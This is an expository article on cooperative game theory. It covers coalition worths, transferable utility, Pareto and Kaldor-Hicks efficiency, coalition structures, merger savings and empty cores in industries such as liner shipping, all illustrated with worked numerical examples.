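# Judging Coalitions: Economic Efficiency, the Core and the Shapley Value

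## Coalitions, what they are worth, and how the worth is divided

Cooperative game theory is the study of groups whose members can make binding agreements and must divide what they earn or spend. It is one of the two branches of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others choose. In the other branch, non-cooperative game theory, players keep an agreement only if doing so serves their own interest, and the theorist has to specify who moves when and who knows what. Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that predictions of this kind can depend on those details. In the cooperative approach, the theorist leaves them out, starts from what each possible group could achieve, and tries to work out from that alone what each member will or should get.

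Suppose three firms, A, B and C, earn nothing from a project if each works alone. A and B together would earn 90, A and C 70, B and C 50, and all three 120. Joining together looks right, since no other arrangement earns as much, but whether the agreement lasts depends on how they split the 120. If C proposes equal shares of 40, A and B can do better by dropping C and taking 45 each. C, who now has nothing, can offer A 50 of the 70 they would earn together and keep 20. B may then outbid C. *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025) uses these numbers to illustrate how one proposal can displace another when some group can give each of its members more. It is not obvious whether any division of the 120 would stop the bidding, and most of the theory addresses questions of this kind.

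### Players and coalitions

The firms are the players. A coalition is any non-empty group of players who can make a binding agreement, including a single player on its own. Three players, A, B and C, can form seven coalitions: ABC, AB, AC, BC, A, B and C. In general, n players can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, so ten players can form 1,023. The coalition of all players is called the grand coalition, written N.

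The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the most that S can obtain for its members without outside help. For the three firms, v(AB) = 90, v(ABC) = 120 and v(C) = 0. The full list of worths is the characteristic function.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines v(S) as what the coalition can win for certain, whatever the other players do. This definition is sometimes too cautious. Outsiders may be able to ruin a coalition only by ruining themselves as well, which they would probably never do, so a worth calculated as if they would is too low. Shapley therefore stipulates that the worst threats do almost no harm to the players who make them. The problem does not arise for the three firms, because the 90 that A and B can earn does not depend on what C does.

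Two small cases of Shapley's show where worths come from. In one, a landlord owns a cornfield and the other players are peasants without land. A coalition that lacks the landlord produces nothing, while the landlord and k peasants produce whatever crop k workers can raise. In the other, some players own one right glove each and some own one left glove each. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove for nothing, so a coalition's worth in dollars is the number of pairs it can make up:

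v(S) = the smaller of (right gloves in S, left gloves in S).

A coalition of three right-glove owners and two left-glove owners is worth 2 dollars. The three right-glove owners alone are worth 0. In both cases the members' land, labour or gloves determine the worth before anyone decides how to divide it.

### Divisions and transferable utility

A division is a list of payoffs, one for each player, that shares out the worth of a coalition. For example, (40, 40, 40) and (50, 40, 30) both divide the firms' 120 among A, B and C, in that order. An older word for a division is "imputation", which von Neumann and Morgenstern use in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* for a statement of how the total proceeds are distributed among the participants.

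The weakest condition on a division is individual rationality, which requires that each player get at least what it could earn alone. In symbols, xᵢ ≥ v({i}) for every player i, where xᵢ is player i's payoff. Each firm earns 0 alone, so the condition excludes only divisions with a negative payoff, such as (80, 50, −10). If C could earn 35 alone, the condition would also exclude (50, 40, 30). Individual rationality doesn't account for what pairs could earn together, so the equal split (40, 40, 40) satisfies it even though A and B would rather leave together.

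All this takes for granted that the firms can split 120 in any proportions they like. That is the assumption of transferable utility: members can divide a coalition's worth in any way, as with money. ("Utility" is the economist's term for how much a person values an outcome.) Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, take the idea apart and find two assumptions in it. The rules must allow side payments, meaning money that passes between players on top of whatever the joint action itself brings them. And each player's utility must have the form

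U(x, m) = u(x) + m,

where x is the outcome and m the money the player receives, or pays if m is negative. An extra dollar then counts for the same whatever the outcome and however rich the player already is.

No one values money exactly as the formula assumes. Kaneko and Wooders defend it as an approximation that holds when payments are small relative to the players' incomes. The approximation becomes doubtful in large games, where a division may require some player to pay more than they have. Kaneko and Wooders also point out that u(x) measures only how much money a player would give up to get one outcome rather than another. So, contrary to a common misunderstanding, the formula does not require comparing A's satisfaction with B's.

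Their example of three voters shows how much side payments matter. The voters choose between x and y by majority. Voters 1 and 2 each value x at 10 and y at 0; voter 3 values x at 0 and y at 15. With side payments, the three together are worth 20, because they can choose x and then redistribute the money. If voters 1 and 2 each pay 5 to voter 3, for instance, the result is (5, 5, 10). Without side payments, only (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15) are possible. A single number is therefore enough to describe each coalition when side payments are allowed, but not when they are banned, because the voters can no longer divide the 20 as they like. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) handles such cases by replacing the number v(S) with the set of all payoff lists that the coalition can secure for its members. Much of the theory carries over, though the proofs are harder.

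### Superadditivity and four games

A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions never lose in total by merging. For any coalitions S and T with no member in common,

v(S and T together) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

For the three firms, v(ABC) = 120 is more than v(AB) + v(C) = 90 + 0. Superadditivity is usually expected because a merged coalition can always let its two parts carry on as before. Aumann's version of the condition is that whatever two coalitions can achieve separately, they can also achieve together. If v(S ∪ T) = v(S) + v(T) for all disjoint coalitions S and T, nobody gains from joining anyone. If merging loses money, for example because large groups are costly to run, the players earn the most in total by splitting into the efficient partition, which is the set of separate coalitions with the largest total worth.

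In a superadditive game, merging two separate coalitions never lowers the total, so the grand coalition earns at least as much as any other arrangement. Textbook writers often then assume that the grand coalition will form. Shinoda and Funaki question that step because, in some superadditive games, every division of the total leaves some group able to do better on its own.

Four games with players A, B and C serve as numerical examples for the tests. Shinoda and Funaki took them from an earlier bargaining experiment by John Nash and colleagues (2012). In each game, the grand coalition is worth 120 and a single player is worth 0, so the games differ only in what the pairs can earn.

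| Coalition | Game I | Game II | Game III | Game IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| AB | 70 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| AC | 50 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| BC | 30 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| A, B or C alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three firms are playing Game II. All four games are superadditive. Checking this takes two steps, because three players can merge in only two ways. First, two single players, worth 0 + 0, can form a pair, and every pair in the table is worth more than 0. Second, a pair can join with the remaining player. Apart, they are worth at most 100 + 0, in Games III and IV, and together they are worth 120.

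A has the strongest position in every game, because the two most valuable pairs both include A, and C has the weakest. From Game I to Game IV, no pair's worth falls and the grand coalition's worth stays at 120, so the pairs have more and more to gain by leaving and there is no more to offer them for staying. Superadditivity does not reflect this change, but the tests of stability and fairness do, and they give different results for the four games.

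### The same problem with costs

Often the players have a bill to share and no profit. Suppose three towns each need a water supply. Any town that builds its own pays 100. A joint system costs 110 for A and B, 130 for A and C, 150 for B and C, and 180 for all three. Write C(S) for the lowest cost of serving the members of S. What a coalition saves by building jointly is the sum of its members' separate costs minus the joint cost:

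v(S) = (sum of C({i}) over the members i of S) − C(S).

A and B save 200 − 110 = 90, A and C save 70, B and C save 50, and the three together save 300 − 180 = 120. These are the worths of Game II, so the results for the three firms also apply to the three towns. If the towns divide the savings as (50, 40, 30), A pays 50, B pays 60 and C pays 70, which adds up to the 180 they need.

The inequalities reverse when they are written in terms of costs. Individual rationality requires that no town pay more than its separate cost of 100, and the counterpart of superadditivity is that serving two groups jointly never costs more than serving them separately. Savings figures, however, leave out the size of the original bills. If one town's separate cost were 1,000 and another's 100, a saving of 40 each would take 4 percent off the first bill and 40 percent off the second, and the smaller town's neighbours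 might not consider that equal treatment.

### Three meanings of "viable"

Someone who asks whether a coalition is viable may be asking about value, about stability or about fairness.

Whether the grand coalition creates value depends only on how much each coalition is worth. It does in all four games, because it earns 120 and the players can earn at most 100 in any other arrangement.

A division of the value is stable if no player or group of players can do better by leaving. The stable divisions make up the core, which can be empty even when cooperation creates value. Shinoda and Funaki give another example with three firms, in which the pairs are worth 100, 80 and 70 and the grand coalition is again worth 120. That game is superadditive too, but whatever division the three firms agree on, some pair can do better on its own.

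A division can also be stable and look unfair. In Shapley's glove market, suppose two players each own a right glove, a third owns a left glove, and a pair is worth a dollar. If either right-glove owner asks for part of the dollar, the other can offer to take less, until the left-glove owner keeps all of it. No group can do better by leaving, but the right-glove owners get nothing even though a pair needs a right glove as much as a left one. The Shapley value, which pays each player an average of what they add to the coalitions they might join, gives each right-glove owner about 17 cents.

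Serrano treats the core as a prediction of what players who are free to regroup will settle on, and the Shapley value as a recommendation about what they deserve. He adds that this may oversimplify, and that authors disagree about which solution is a prediction and which is a recommendation.

Stability is the oldest idea in the theory. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth described traders who make a contract and drop it when a better one comes along. He called a contract that no further recontracting can change a "final settlement". Game theory is usually dated from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book of 1944. They saw that when any two of three players can profit by combining, the split between two allies depends on what each could get from the third, so alliances that never form still affect the one that does. They therefore looked for whole systems of divisions instead of a single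 best one. Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in his 1953 doctoral dissertation. In 1959 Donald Gillies gave Edgeworth's idea its game-theoretic definition, the core. According to Aumann, von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used the core, but Gillies was the first to define it explicitly.

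## Pareto efficiency: whether members could all do better

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), is a change that helps someone and harms no one. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement is feasible. Suppose the three firms of Game II earn their 120 together but pay out only (40, 40, 30) and leave 10 in a joint account. Giving the 10 to any one firm would help it without harming the other two, so the outcome is inefficient.

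This is called strong Pareto efficiency. An outcome is weakly efficient if no feasible change would make every player better off. Suppose two players can choose only between the payoffs (10, 0) and (10, 5), and neither can pay the other. At (10, 0) the second player could gain 5 without the first losing anything, so the outcome is not strongly efficient, but it is weakly efficient because the first player cannot get more than 10. If the players could transfer money, the second could hand over 1 of the extra 5, and both would gain at (11, 4). With transferable utility, the weak and strong forms are equivalent because the players can always share one player's gain among everyone.

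### The test when players can share money

With transferable utility, anyone can check a division for efficiency by adding it up. Kaneko and Wooders prove that an outcome is Pareto efficient for a coalition S exactly when its members' payoffs sum to v(S). The proof has two halves:

- Suppose some change would help one member and harm none. Payments between members cancel out, so the change must raise the total. The total before the change was therefore less than v(S).
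- Suppose the total falls short of v(S) by an amount d. The s members can then switch to the joint action that earns v(S) and use side payments to give each member their old payoff plus d/s. Everyone gains, so the outcome was inefficient.

At (40, 40, 30) in Game II, d is 10 and s is 3, so each firm can have another 3⅓.

The theorem concerns a coalition that has already formed. If the players can also regroup, and can pay each other even across groups, an outcome is efficient when its payoffs add up to the largest total that any grouping can produce. In Games I to IV that total is 120.

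Whether an outcome is Pareto efficient can depend on whether side payments are allowed. In Kaneko and Wooders's vote between (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15), both outcomes are efficient if the voters cannot pay one another, because switching either way harms someone. If they can, (0, 0, 15) is inefficient because its total is lower. Voters 1 and 2 could each pay 8 to voter 3 to accept (10, 10, 0), giving (2, 2, 16), which all three prefer to (0, 0, 15).

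### Three uses of the word "efficiency"

Authors use "efficient" for a division that distributes everything, for a division whose payoffs add up to the grand coalition's worth, v(N), and for a way of grouping the players that produces the largest total worth. These differences rarely matter in a superadditive game, because the grand coalition always reaches the largest total. They matter when two players are worth 5 each alone and only 8 together, since payoffs that add up to v(N) then total 8, while staying apart produces 10.

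| Arrangement | Payoffs | Shares out all that the players earn | Payoffs sum to v(N) = 8 | Reaches the largest total, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, with 1 left over | (4, 3) | No | No | No |
| Together, sharing everything | (4, 4) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apart | (5, 5) | Yes | No | Yes |

Shapley derived his value partly from the efficiency axiom, which requires payoffs to sum to v(N). If two players would earn 5 each alone but only 8 together, the division (4, 4) satisfies the axiom but wastes 2. They can reach (5, 5) only by breaking the axiom. Serrano remarks that the axiom ought to have a different name. It guarantees economic efficiency if the game is superadditive, but otherwise the players may earn more in total by splitting up.

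A division of the 8 such as (8, 0) is less plainly wasteful than (4, 4), because the first player would lose 3 if both simply went back to working alone. Whether (8, 0) is Pareto efficient depends on whether players who work separately can still pay each other. If they can, the second player could offer the first 3 of the 5 earned alone, and the result, (8, 2), would improve on (8, 0). If they cannot, no change helps one player without harming the other, so (8, 0) is efficient even though its total is 2 below the maximum. It is still unlikely to last, because the second player can leave and earn 5.

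### Coalition structures and the efficient partition

A coalition structure is a partition of the players into separate coalitions. Aumann and Dreze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, worked out how the main solutions of cooperative game theory apply when the players divide into several groups. Their central condition is that each group shares out exactly its own worth, with no payments between groups. They call it "relative efficiency" because it requires each group to waste nothing but does not address whether the players have chosen the right groups.

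To judge the grouping itself, Aumann and Dreze define a second game in which each coalition may split up whenever splitting pays:

v̂(S) = the largest value of v(S₁) + v(S₂) + … over all partitions of S into separate coalitions S₁, S₂, ….

The function v̂ is the superadditive cover of v. A partition is efficient if its total worth equals v̂(N). For the two players, v̂(N) is 10, so the efficient partition keeps them separate.

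Players who merge cannot always keep acting as they did separately. Aumann and Dreze explain that acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal, and that sharing the proceeds can change how people behave. If two independent farmers pool their work and income, each may work with less care, and the farms may produce less than before despite a better division of labour.

Rules that set a limit for each applicant can have the same effect. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) gives as examples public grants with a maximum award per recipient, limits on how much radio spectrum one licensee may hold, and airport slot rules. If two players can each obtain an award worth 1, but the rules treat them as one applicant after they merge, merging reduces their total from 2 to 1. They may still have other reasons to merge.

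Players do not always find the efficient partition. Aumann and Dreze point out that poor communication is a common reason large groups lose value, and it may also prevent the players from forming the best smaller groups.

A partition can also look inefficient because the worths omit something the members value. Aumann and Dreze give the example of the world's academics, who are divided among countries. A large country such as the United States could probably employ all the professors of a small one such as Israel at higher salaries, so the division is inefficient in money terms. The professors stay because they prefer to live at home. This preference could be included in the worths, but it is hard to measure and to convey to colleagues. Including it would also weaken the bargaining position of the professors most attached to their country, since they could not credibly threaten to leave.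 Everyone might agree to keep such attachments out of salary negotiations. A calculation based on salaries alone would then show a loss, though the professors would not regard it as one.

### Cohesive efficiency

If splitting up earns more, v(N) seems the wrong starting point for deciding what each player should get. In *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games*, Béal, Casajus and colleagues (2019) therefore replace the efficiency axiom with cohesive efficiency, which requires the payoffs to add up to v̂(N), the largest total worth of any partition. The two players would then share 10 instead of 8.

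One of their examples involves three players who own parts of a transport network. A coalition earns 8 for moving a load from a source to a destination, minus the cost of the cheapest route its members own. If the players are A, B and C, the worths are:

| A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The grand coalition moves one load and earns 6. If A works alone while B and C work together, they move two loads and earn 3 + 4 = 7. If A and B work together while C works alone, they also earn 5 + 2 = 7. Béal and colleagues use this tie to argue against fixing a coalition structure in advance. Under Aumann and Dreze's condition, A would get exactly 3 in the first partition and would share 5 with B in the second. The totals are equal, so they give no reason to prefer either partition. Cohesive efficiency requires only that the three players share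 7, but this may require payments between players who work in separate groups.

The gap in the transport example results from a modelling choice, which is to define each coalition's worth by a single load. If the grand coalition could send two loads at once, it would be worth 7 and the gap would disappear. Whether v(N) is really below the best total therefore depends on what prevents a single coalition from running its parts separately. In the farmers' case the obstacle is real, because the loss comes from sharing the income.

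When v(N) already equals the largest total, the old axiom and the new one agree. Otherwise they differ, and Béal and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both cohesive efficiency and additivity, another of Shapley's axioms. Additivity requires each player's payoff in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's payoffs in each. For example, if two players are worth 5 each alone and 8 together in one game, cohesive efficiency requires them to share 10. If they are worth 0 each alone and 4 together in another, they must share 4. In the sum of the games, they are worth 5 each alone and 12 together, so cohesive efficiency requires them to share 12, but additivity requires 14.

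Other ways of defining the Shapley value still work after the change, and one of them gives the ordinary Shapley value of the superadditive cover. *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* (2025) applies cohesive efficiency to a different family of rules, which divide a surplus equally or proportionally.

### Who gets the total, and who counts

In Game I, (120, 0, 0), (40, 40, 40) and (0, 0, 120) are all Pareto efficient, since each adds up to 120 and any change would leave someone with less. The division (40, 40, 39) is inefficient because it wastes 1, yet many people would think it better than (120, 0, 0). B and C would not agree to move from (40, 40, 39) to (120, 0, 0), since they would lose everything. Pareto efficiency rules out only waste, so a player who objects to (120, 0, 0) has to appeal to stability or fairness.

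The result also depends on whose payoffs the test includes. A cartel, a group of sellers who agree to restrict competition, can be efficient for its members while harming their customers. *An Inside Look at a Cartel at Work* (Griffin, 2000), a speech by a US Justice Department official, describes how the five main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, fixed prices worldwide in the 1990s. At a meeting in Hawaii, which the FBI recorded, their executives set a North American truckload price of $1.16, to take effect the next day. They also divided up sales volumes. Any firm that had sold more than its share by the end of the year had to buy the excess quantity from firms that had sold less, which reduced the temptation to cheat. *The Global Lysine Price-Fixing Conspiracy of 1992–1995* (Connor, 1997) estimates that buyers were overcharged by at least $70 million.

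Whether a cartel is efficient can depend on who counts as a player. Suppose a cartel raises its members' profits by 60 and costs their customers 80. The customers lose more than the cartel gains because some of them stop buying at the higher price, and those sales would have benefited both sides. If only the producers are players, and 60 is the most they can gain, the cartel is efficient. If the customers are players too, it is inefficient, because it loses the group 20 overall. The customers could pay the producers 70 to restore the old price, and both sides would be better off. That deal would be efficient, but so would a return to the old price with no payment, which most people would find fairer.

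### Compensation that could be paid and compensation that is

Few large changes are Pareto improvements, because somebody nearly always loses. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test: a change is desirable if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* recounts Kaldor's example, the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought it was enough to show that compensation was possible, and that whether landowners should receive it was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

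One objection to the Kaldor-Hicks test is that the losers may never be compensated. A 2008 column on Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of a dam that supplies power to towns but floods the fields of the farmers in the valley, leaving them with hillside grazing. Suppose the townspeople gain 100 after paying for the dam and the farmers lose 60. The dam passes the test because the townspeople could pay the farmers 60 and keep 40, but if they pay nothing, the farmers are 60 worse off. The column also reports the objection that, even with compensation, the change may make rich gainers much richer and leave poor losers as poor as before.

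The test can also give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass when the change brings more of one good and less of another. Suppose situation X gives two people utilities of (2, 6), and redistributing its goods could give them (7, 3). Situation Y gives them (6, 2), and redistributing its goods could give them (3, 7). A move from X to Y passes because (3, 7) is better for both than (2, 6). A move back also passes because (7, 3) is better for both than (6, 2).

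Feldman notes that the contradiction cannot arise when there is only one good, such as money. Redistributing money does not change the total, so a change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test only if the total rises, and its reversal then fails. The same holds in games with transferable utility, where the test amounts to choosing the larger total and a partition is efficient if no other has a larger total.

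A binding agreement also partly answers the objection about unpaid compensation. The members of a coalition agree on the payments as well as the joint action, and a player who would lose by joining can refuse. If the townspeople need the farmers' consent to flood the valley, the farmers can insist on at least 60 before they sign, and the contract obliges the townspeople to pay it. The Coase theorem, a result about bargaining over such harms, also builds on the possibility of agreeing on compensation.

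This reply applies only to people whose consent the coalition needs. The lysine producers compensated one another under their agreement but paid their customers nothing. If a government can flood the valley without asking the farmers, the towns could afford to compensate them, since the total is 100 − 60 = 40, but the farmers will be compensated only if someone decides to do it.

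## Production efficiency and the lowest cost per unit

Production efficiency means producing a given output at the lowest possible cost. For a group S, C(S) is the lowest cost of serving its members. A group that spends more than C(S) can make every member better off by cutting its spending and dividing the savings. But low cost does not guarantee that the group will stay together. Even if four people share the cheapest service available to them, three of them may do better by leaving.

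### Technical, cost and scale efficiency

In 1951 the economist Tjalling Koopmans defined a producer as technically efficient if it cannot increase any output without reducing another output or using more of some input. The definition resembles Pareto efficiency, with goods in place of people. Michael Farrell developed a way to measure technical efficiency in 1957. In *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004) consider this his most lasting achievement.

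Farrell's score is the smallest fraction of a producer's inputs that would be enough for the same output. If a workshop makes 100 chairs a week with 10 workers and 10 machines but needs only 8 of each, its score is 0.8. A producer that scores 1 may not meet Koopmans's definition of efficiency. If a job needs exactly 4 workers and 2 machines, a workshop with 4 workers and 3 machines cannot cut both inputs in the same proportion and still do the job, so it scores 1 even though one machine is idle.

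Cost efficiency also requires the cheapest mix of inputs. If a worker costs 30 and a machine 10, the chair workshop spends 400, and with 8 of each it would spend 320. Suppose the cheapest way to make 100 chairs is with 6 workers and 10 machines, for 280. The workshop's cost efficiency is then

280/400 = (320/400) × (280/320) = 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7.

The factor 0.8 is the technical score, and the factor 0.875, allocative efficiency, measures the loss from choosing an expensive mix. Aparicio (2013) shows that the two scores can differ considerably depending on how the analyst separates them.

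Scale efficiency means producing the quantity at which average cost is lowest. A workshop that cuts its cost to 2.80 per chair is still not scale efficient if a workshop twice as large could make chairs for 2.50 each. It can reduce wasted labour by itself, but it can grow only if someone wants more chairs. Similarly, a coalition that serves its own members can change its scale only by gaining or losing members.

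### What a merger could save

A merger can reduce waste, improve the mix of inputs and change the scale of production at once. A forecast of the total saving therefore doesn't show how much of it requires a merger. *Estimating the Potential Gains from Mergers* (Bogetoft and Wang, 1999) separates these effects for 70 Danish offices that advise farmers. Each office is a cooperative owned by the farmers in its region.

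Bogetoft and Wang first add up the inputs and outputs of the offices that might merge. The inputs are two kinds of staff, computing costs, and rent and other expenses. The outputs are numbers of accounts, budgets and other services. E is the smallest fraction of the combined inputs that would be enough for the combined outputs, and it has three factors:

E = T × H × S.

T measures what the offices could save separately by matching the best comparable offices. H, for "harmony", measures what they could then save by better balancing their staff and work while staying at their average size. S measures the effect of moving from the average size to the combined size. A factor below 1 is a saving and a factor above 1 is a loss. Bogetoft and Wang estimate what is possible using data envelopment analysis, which compares each office with combinations of the best-performing offices. The method doesn't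 require prices, so the results are proportions of inputs rather than sums of money.

Three of the mergers they examined came out as follows:

| Offices | Total, E | Separate improvement, T | Mix, H | Size, S | Merging alone, H × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 48 | 0.841 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.017 | 0.841 |
| 46 and 49 | 0.739 | 0.844 | 0.833 | 1.051 | 0.875 |
| 12 and 17 | 0.875 | 0.829 | 0.940 | 1.123 | 1.056 |

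Offices 47 and 48 could save 15.88 percent of their inputs by merging, although neither had any waste to remove by itself. A better mix saves 17.3 percent, but the larger size offsets a little of that. On these figures, the two offices would save more by staying separate and exchanging staff and work under a contract. Offices 12 and 17 could save about 17 percent without merging, which is more than the 12.5 percent they appear to gain from a merger. Merging after making those savings would raise their input needs by 5.6 percent.

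The estimates depend heavily on assumptions about size. Bogetoft and Wang examined 458 possible mergers of two or three offices within 50 kilometres of each other. When they assumed that size has no effect on productivity, 409 of the mergers saved inputs beyond what the offices could save separately. When they allowed size to affect productivity, only 41 did. A merged office that could run its old offices as independent divisions would never need more inputs than they did, so the predicted losses from merging assume that it can't. Counting accounts and budgets also leaves out the quality of the advice and its effect on farms. Bogetoft and Wang (2005) later published the same method and application as a journal article.

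### When one group is cheapest

Costs are subadditive if they satisfy the counterpart of superadditivity:

C(S and T together) ≤ C(S) + C(T).

If this holds for all separate groups, one group can serve everyone at least as cheaply as several could. Economists call an industry with such costs a natural monopoly.

Consider a workshop that s identical members share. It costs 90 to rent, and crowding adds 10s², so

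C(s) = 90 + 10s².

| Members, s | Total cost | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 130 | 65 |
| 3 | 180 | 60 |
| 4 | 250 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 340 | 68 |
| 6 | 450 | 75 |

Cost per member is U-shaped. It falls at first because more people share the rent, and rises after the third member because crowding gets worse quickly.

With four members, one workshop is the cheapest arrangement at 250, compared with 260 for two pairs and 280 for a group of three plus a single member. But if the four share the bill equally, each pays 62.5, and any three could leave and pay 60 each. Their departure would raise the total cost by 30, and the increase would fall on the fourth member, who would pay 100.

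With five members, the efficient partition is a group of three and a pair, which cost 180 + 130 = 310 in total. One workshop for all five would cost 340. Suppose A, B and C pay 60 each, while D and E pay 65 each. D and E can invite C to join them and pay 58, while they pay 61 each. All three then pay less than before, but A and B are left as a pair paying 65 each, and they can make C a similar offer. Payments between the groups would not solve the problem, because however the five divide the 310, the three who pay the most pay at least 186 in total and could have their own workshop for 180.

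With six members, two groups of three have the lowest total cost, 360. Each member pays 60, and since no group of any size can serve its members for less than 60 each, nobody has a reason to move.

### The rule for identical members

The stand-alone test requires that no group be charged more than it would cost to serve that group alone. When members are identical, the test reduces to a comparison of averages. A single group of n members can find charges that pass exactly when its cost per member is no higher than that of any smaller group:

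C(n)/n ≤ C(s)/s for every s smaller than n.

The proof works in both directions.

- Suppose the inequality holds. Charge every member C(n)/n. Any s members then pay s × C(n)/n in total, which is at most C(s), so no group pays more than its stand-alone cost.
- Suppose some smaller size s has a lower cost per member. However the n members divide C(n), the s members who pay the most pay at least the average, so they pay at least s × C(n)/n in total. That is more than C(s), so they can leave and save money.

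The workshop passes the test with one, two or three members and fails with four, five or six. The second half of the proof shows that unequal charges would not help with four members. The three who pay the most must together pay at least 187.5, but they could run their own workshop for 180.

If no smaller group has a lower cost per member, no combination of smaller groups can have a lower total cost, so a group that passes this test is always the cheapest arrangement for its members. Subadditive costs make a single group cheapest but do not guarantee that it is stable, as the four members found. Cost per member does not have to fall with each added member. If it is 100, 90, 95 and 85 for groups of one to four, the group of four passes even though the third member raised the average.

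### Industries with U-shaped average cost

Firms and their customers can face the same problem as the workshop's members. In *Economic Theory and the Core* (1978), Lester Telser argued that competition between firms with U-shaped average costs may have no stable outcome. *Competition and Cooperation in Liner Shipping* (Sjostrom 2009) explains why. Suppose each firm has a fixed cost that it can avoid by not operating. It will then produce nothing if the price is below its lowest average cost. At exactly that price, a firm that operates produces the quantity at which its average cost is lowest. If that quantity is 3 units, identical firms can together supply 3, 6 or 9 units, and supply matches demand only if buyers happen to want a multiple of 3. If buyers want 4 units, one firm supplies too little, but a slightly higher price attracts another firm, and the two supply too much.

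*Industry Total Cost Functions and the Status of the Core* (Telser, 1991) shows more generally that an industry of identical firms with U-shaped average costs cannot have a competitive equilibrium for every ordinary demand curve. Such an equilibrium requires a core, which exists only if returns to scale never decrease for the industry as a whole.

Sjostrom illustrates the difficulty with an example from the economist George Bittlingmayer. A taxi to the airport costs £5 and holds two passengers, each of whom would pay up to £10 for the trip. If A, B and C all want to go, they need two taxis, and their total gain is 30 − 10 = £20. But any two of them can share one taxi and gain 20 − 5 = £15, so each pair must receive at least £15 to stay in the group. Adding the requirements for the three pairs counts each passenger twice, so the total gain must be at least 45 / 2 = £22.50, but only £20 is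 available. With a fourth passenger, two full taxis would serve everyone and the problem would disappear.

Passengers who are friends might split the fare three ways. Sellers might merge, or agree on prices and capacity. So an agreement that looks like a cartel could make stable trade possible, and the authorities might do harm by banning it. Telser's followers applied this argument mainly to liner shipping, which carries cargo on a regular schedule. A ship has to sail whether or not it is full, and a line cannot store the unsold space. From the 1870s, lines on many routes formed "conferences", which set common prices and sometimes limited the number of sailings.

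*Collusion in Ocean Shipping* (Sjostrom, 1989) finds that evidence from shipping conferences favours the empty-core explanation over the cartel explanation. Output was higher where conferences had a larger market share, whereas a monopoly would be expected to restrict it. Conferences were also more dominant where demand varied more. Stephen Craig Pirrong found in 1992 that average costs on routes from the US Atlantic coast to Europe fell over a wide range of output, as the empty-core theory requires.

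Sjostrom's later survey, however, reports a finding that passenger cartels reduced westward migration across the Atlantic by 20 to 25 percent in the first decade of the twentieth century. One study of freight rates found that they fell when a conference lost market share, but another found no such effect. Bockrath (2016) describes supporters of the empty-core explanation as a minority and says that many other authors treat conferences as profit-maximizing cartels.

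The legal scholar John Shepard Wiley made the best-known attack on this use of the theory in *Antitrust and Core Theory* (1987). He argued that Telser's followers had not shown that empty cores caused even a modest problem in modern industry, and warned that firms allowed to limit output for the sake of stability would be tempted to abuse the permission. Another objection to the model is that a firm that foresees losses after entering a market may stay out, so a brief period of high prices need not attract too many entrants. Shipping lines can also add less than a whole ship by leasing space on one another's vessels, so capacity is easier to adjust than the model assumes.

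In a reply to Wiley, *The Economic Problem of Fixed Costs and What Legal Research Can Contribute* (Bittlingmayer, 1989) argues only that banning cartels can have costs as well as benefits where fixed costs are substantial. Bittlingmayer denies having claimed that a ban must leave an industry with too little capacity, since firms can also merge or collude tacitly. Bittlingmayer also concedes that one piece of evidence, a comparison of a cast-iron pipe cartel's profit margins with its costs, is quite sensitive to how one adjusts for changes in the price level.

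Telser (1994), in *The Usefulness of Core Theory in Economics*, blames the theory's reputation for abstraction on the way general equilibrium theorists use it, and argues that it suits practical questions about industries. Telser (1996), in *Competition and the Core*, shows that charging firms for trading outside a central market can restore the core, so price-fixing is not the only possible remedy for an empty core. The same device works for the four workshop members. If anyone who leaves has to pay 2.5, three leavers pay 180 + 7.5 = 187.5 in total, the same as if they stay.

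The core is indeed empty, but the problem may be small in a large market. With 100 workshop members, the cheapest arrangement is 32 groups of three and one group of four, which costs 6,010 in total. If all 100 share that cost equally, each pays 60.1, so three people who leave to form their own group save only 0.1 each. The trouble of moving could easily outweigh that saving. The theory is more likely to apply in shipping, where a single vessel can be large relative to the demand on a route.

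Later events have not settled the matter. A US law that took effect in 1999 allowed lines to sign confidential contracts with customers, and conferences lost most of their control over prices. Scheduled shipping survived, which is evidence against the view that it depended on price-fixing by conferences. But the lines also merged and shared ships more, and Telser's followers would expect them to seek such alternatives. Because this explanation fits cartels, mergers and alliances alike, observing that firms cooperate does little to test it. Evidence on whether cooperation raises or lowers output is more useful.

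### When members differ

Cost per member can mislead when some members are more expensive to serve. Suppose towns P and Q are close to a power station and town R is far away. The costs of connecting them are:

| Towns served | Cost |
|---|---|
| P or Q alone | 40 |
| R alone | 100 |
| P and Q | 50 |
| R with either P or Q | 130 |
| P, Q and R | 140 |

One network for all three towns is the cheapest arrangement. It costs 140, while serving P and Q together and R separately would cost 150. An equal split would charge each town 46.7. P and Q would each pay more than the 40 it costs to connect alone, and together they would pay 93.3 for a service they could have for 50. They would leave, and the three towns would lose the saving of 10.

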